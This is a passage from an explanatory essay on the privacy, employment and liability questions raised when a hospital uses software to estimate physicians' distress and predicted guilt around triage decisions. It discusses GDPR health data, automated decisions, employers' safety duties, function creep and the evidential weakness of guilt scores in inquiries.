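High-risk systems in use before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Once the duties apply, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Until then, the hospital may have to inform or consult its staff under other employment laws.

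### When is an estimate health data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any estimate about an identifiable physician, whatever data it comes from. It gives special protection to health data, which include information that reveals someone's mental health. A prediction that a physician is at risk of moral injury, or a running record of her distress, probably counts as health data, but a prediction that a decision will upset her tonight may not, since being upset is not an illness.

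The Court of Justice has interpreted these protections broadly. In 2022 it held that they cover information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, and in 2023 it held that they apply even if the information is wrong. Most warnings about lasting injury would be false, but they could therefore still be health data.

An employer needs a specific legal ground to process health data. Explicit consent is one, but it must be freely given, and a physician may doubt that she can safely refuse her employer. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023) explored this problem in focus groups with 15 participants and described how power at work could make it hard to say no, leaving consent meaningless. A safer ground for the hospital is occupational medicine, which requires professional secrecy. An occupational health doctor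 could hold the estimate and offer the physician help without showing it to her manager.

The GDPR also gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Removing a physician from intensive care would count as such a decision, though sending one disturbing image to a colleague hardly would. Adding a manager who approves every removal might not exempt the employer from the rule. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a distress score that managers routinely follow.

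Anonymous averages avoid some of these problems, but not in small teams. Suppose ten physicians have an average distress score of 4.0. One of them goes on leave, the other nine scores stay the same, and the average falls to 3.5. Her manager can work out her score:

10 × 4.0 − 9 × 3.5 = 8.5

The hospital would therefore have to report averages only for large groups, and avoid publishing them each time someone joins or leaves.

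### The employer's duty to prevent harm

Employers also have duties that favour looking for distress. A 1989 EU directive requires them to assess risks to workers' health and safety, combat those risks at source, and put collective protection ahead of individual protection. A hospital that finds its physicians distressed by bed shortages should therefore consider opening another bed before it considers monitoring each physician. Testing the triage software on simulated night shifts would also fit these duties, because it can reveal a harmful design without singling anyone out.

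In *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022), the High Court of Australia ruled in favour of Zagi Kozarov, a solicitor whose employer had missed signs of her distress. She prosecuted sexual offences, including offences against children, and developed post-traumatic stress disorder. The Court of Appeal had thought the evidence did not show that she would have agreed to move to other work if her employer had offered it, but the High Court disagreed. The case supports asking staff how they are and offering them a change of work, but it did not require anyone to predict their feelings with software.

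An estimate could also increase an employer's liability. If the hospital's records showed high scores for a physician for six months and nobody contacted her, the hospital would struggle to argue that her illness was unforeseeable. Some employers might therefore prefer not to know, but the duty to assess risks should discourage this, at least for hazards as obvious as rationing beds or reviewing violent images.

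The United States has no federal ban on inferring emotions at work, but the Americans with Disabilities Act requires medical examinations of employees to be job-related and consistent with business necessity. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that a psychological test a company used when choosing managers was a medical examination because it could reveal mental disorders, even though the company wasn't looking for them. A questionnaire about moral injury might also count as a medical examination, but a prediction based on rosters might not, since nobody examines or questions the employee.

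US workplace safety law gives employers less reason to assess distress. Its general duty covers recognised hazards likely to cause death or "serious physical harm", so it is a weak basis for requiring an employer to prevent guilt. Some state laws offer more protection or compensation for psychological injury.

### From support to surveillance

Legal limits on reuse matter because data collected for one purpose tend to be used for others, which is known as function creep. Longo describes how this could happen to people who supervise drone swarms. A system first estimates an operator's workload to take over some tasks. The organisation then has a record of who was overloaded and how often, and managers start using it to decide on promotions or fitness for duty. Eventually the organisation sees the human as the weakest part of the system, which makes further monitoring and automation look like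 the obvious remedy.

The same could happen at the hospital without anyone intending harm. A manager choosing a new head of intensive care might look at the distress scores out of concern for the candidates. The manager might then reject the physician with the highest score, whose score is high because she took the most difficult shifts.

Longo also objects that the system can read the operator increasingly well while its own workings remain hidden. Operators who can't see how a system interprets their bodies may rely on it too much, lose track of the situation or fail to step in when they should. Explaining each change on the screen would help, but Longo argues that no single remedy is enough. A physician might understand exactly why the software gave her a 7 and still lose a promotion over it. The hospital would also need to forbid managers from using the scores and block their access to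 them, so that the rule doesn't depend on managers' goodwill.

The GDPR offers a partial remedy for the imbalance. People can ask an employer for the data it holds about them. If an automated decision significantly affects them, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. But the physician won't think to ask unless she knows the score exists.

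Workers share many of these concerns. In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Some thought such systems could improve their wellbeing, but 32% saw no benefit to themselves. About half worried about privacy, and a third feared unfair decisions about their jobs. Some expected to change their behaviour to suit the system.

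The survey covered emotion monitoring in general, and many respondents were imagining a system they had never used. Overseers who regularly face terrible decisions might value support more. They might also have more to lose, because a score suggesting that a physician can't cope is directly relevant to whether she keeps her role. If she hides her distress to protect her career, the software becomes less accurate and she becomes less likely to ask for help.

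### Could predicted guilt count against an overseer?

After a patient dies, an inquiry might find that the software had predicted guilt of 8 out of 10 for the physician who approved the ranking. Investigators could easily take this as a sign that she knew the decision was wrong.

The score would be poor evidence of that. Dr A, who ignored a warning, and Dr B, who could not have known about the laboratory's mistake, both received an 8. The evidential value of an 8 depends on this ratio:

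chance of an 8 if the physician was at fault / chance of an 8 if she was not

If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the score is no evidence of fault either way. Investigators who thought there was a 30% chance that she had ignored a warning should still think so after seeing the score.

A low guilt score could look just as bad, since a lawyer might present it as a sign that the clinician didn't care. A record with a score for each option would be the most damaging. If the screen predicted 7 for giving the bed to one patient and 2 for giving it to the other, and she chose the second option, the first patient's family might conclude that she had put her own comfort first. Even if she had chosen on medical grounds and never looked at the scores, she would find that hard to prove.

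The record could also help her. A series of high scores would show that the hospital knew how hard these decisions were and kept assigning them to her. That might shift some of the blame from the physician in the moral crumple zone to the people who designed her job.

Longo similarly notes that ordinary logs may show that an operator approved a category but not how uncertain it was. He recommends recording what the operator could have known and the reasons available at the time. For the physician, this would include which warnings appeared, which test results were missing and how long she had to decide, all of which are better evidence of fault than a guess about her feelings.

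A promise of confidentiality would not fully protect an overseer, because courts can order an employer to hand over records. In a 2023 case about a building dispute, one company wanted the other's staff register, kept for tax inspections, as evidence of hours worked. The Court of Justice held that a court may order disclosure of such data, but must weigh the interests of the staff and consider whether less data would be enough.

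The surest protection is not to store individual scores. The welfare software could offer the physician a call with a colleague and then delete the estimate. The hospital would have to adopt this rule in advance, since deleting records after a death could look like a cover-up and might be illegal. This would be harder with high-risk software, because the Act (in Osborne Clarke's text) requires employers to keep automatic logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Auditors looking for manipulation could still do much of their work by testing the software on fictional overseers.
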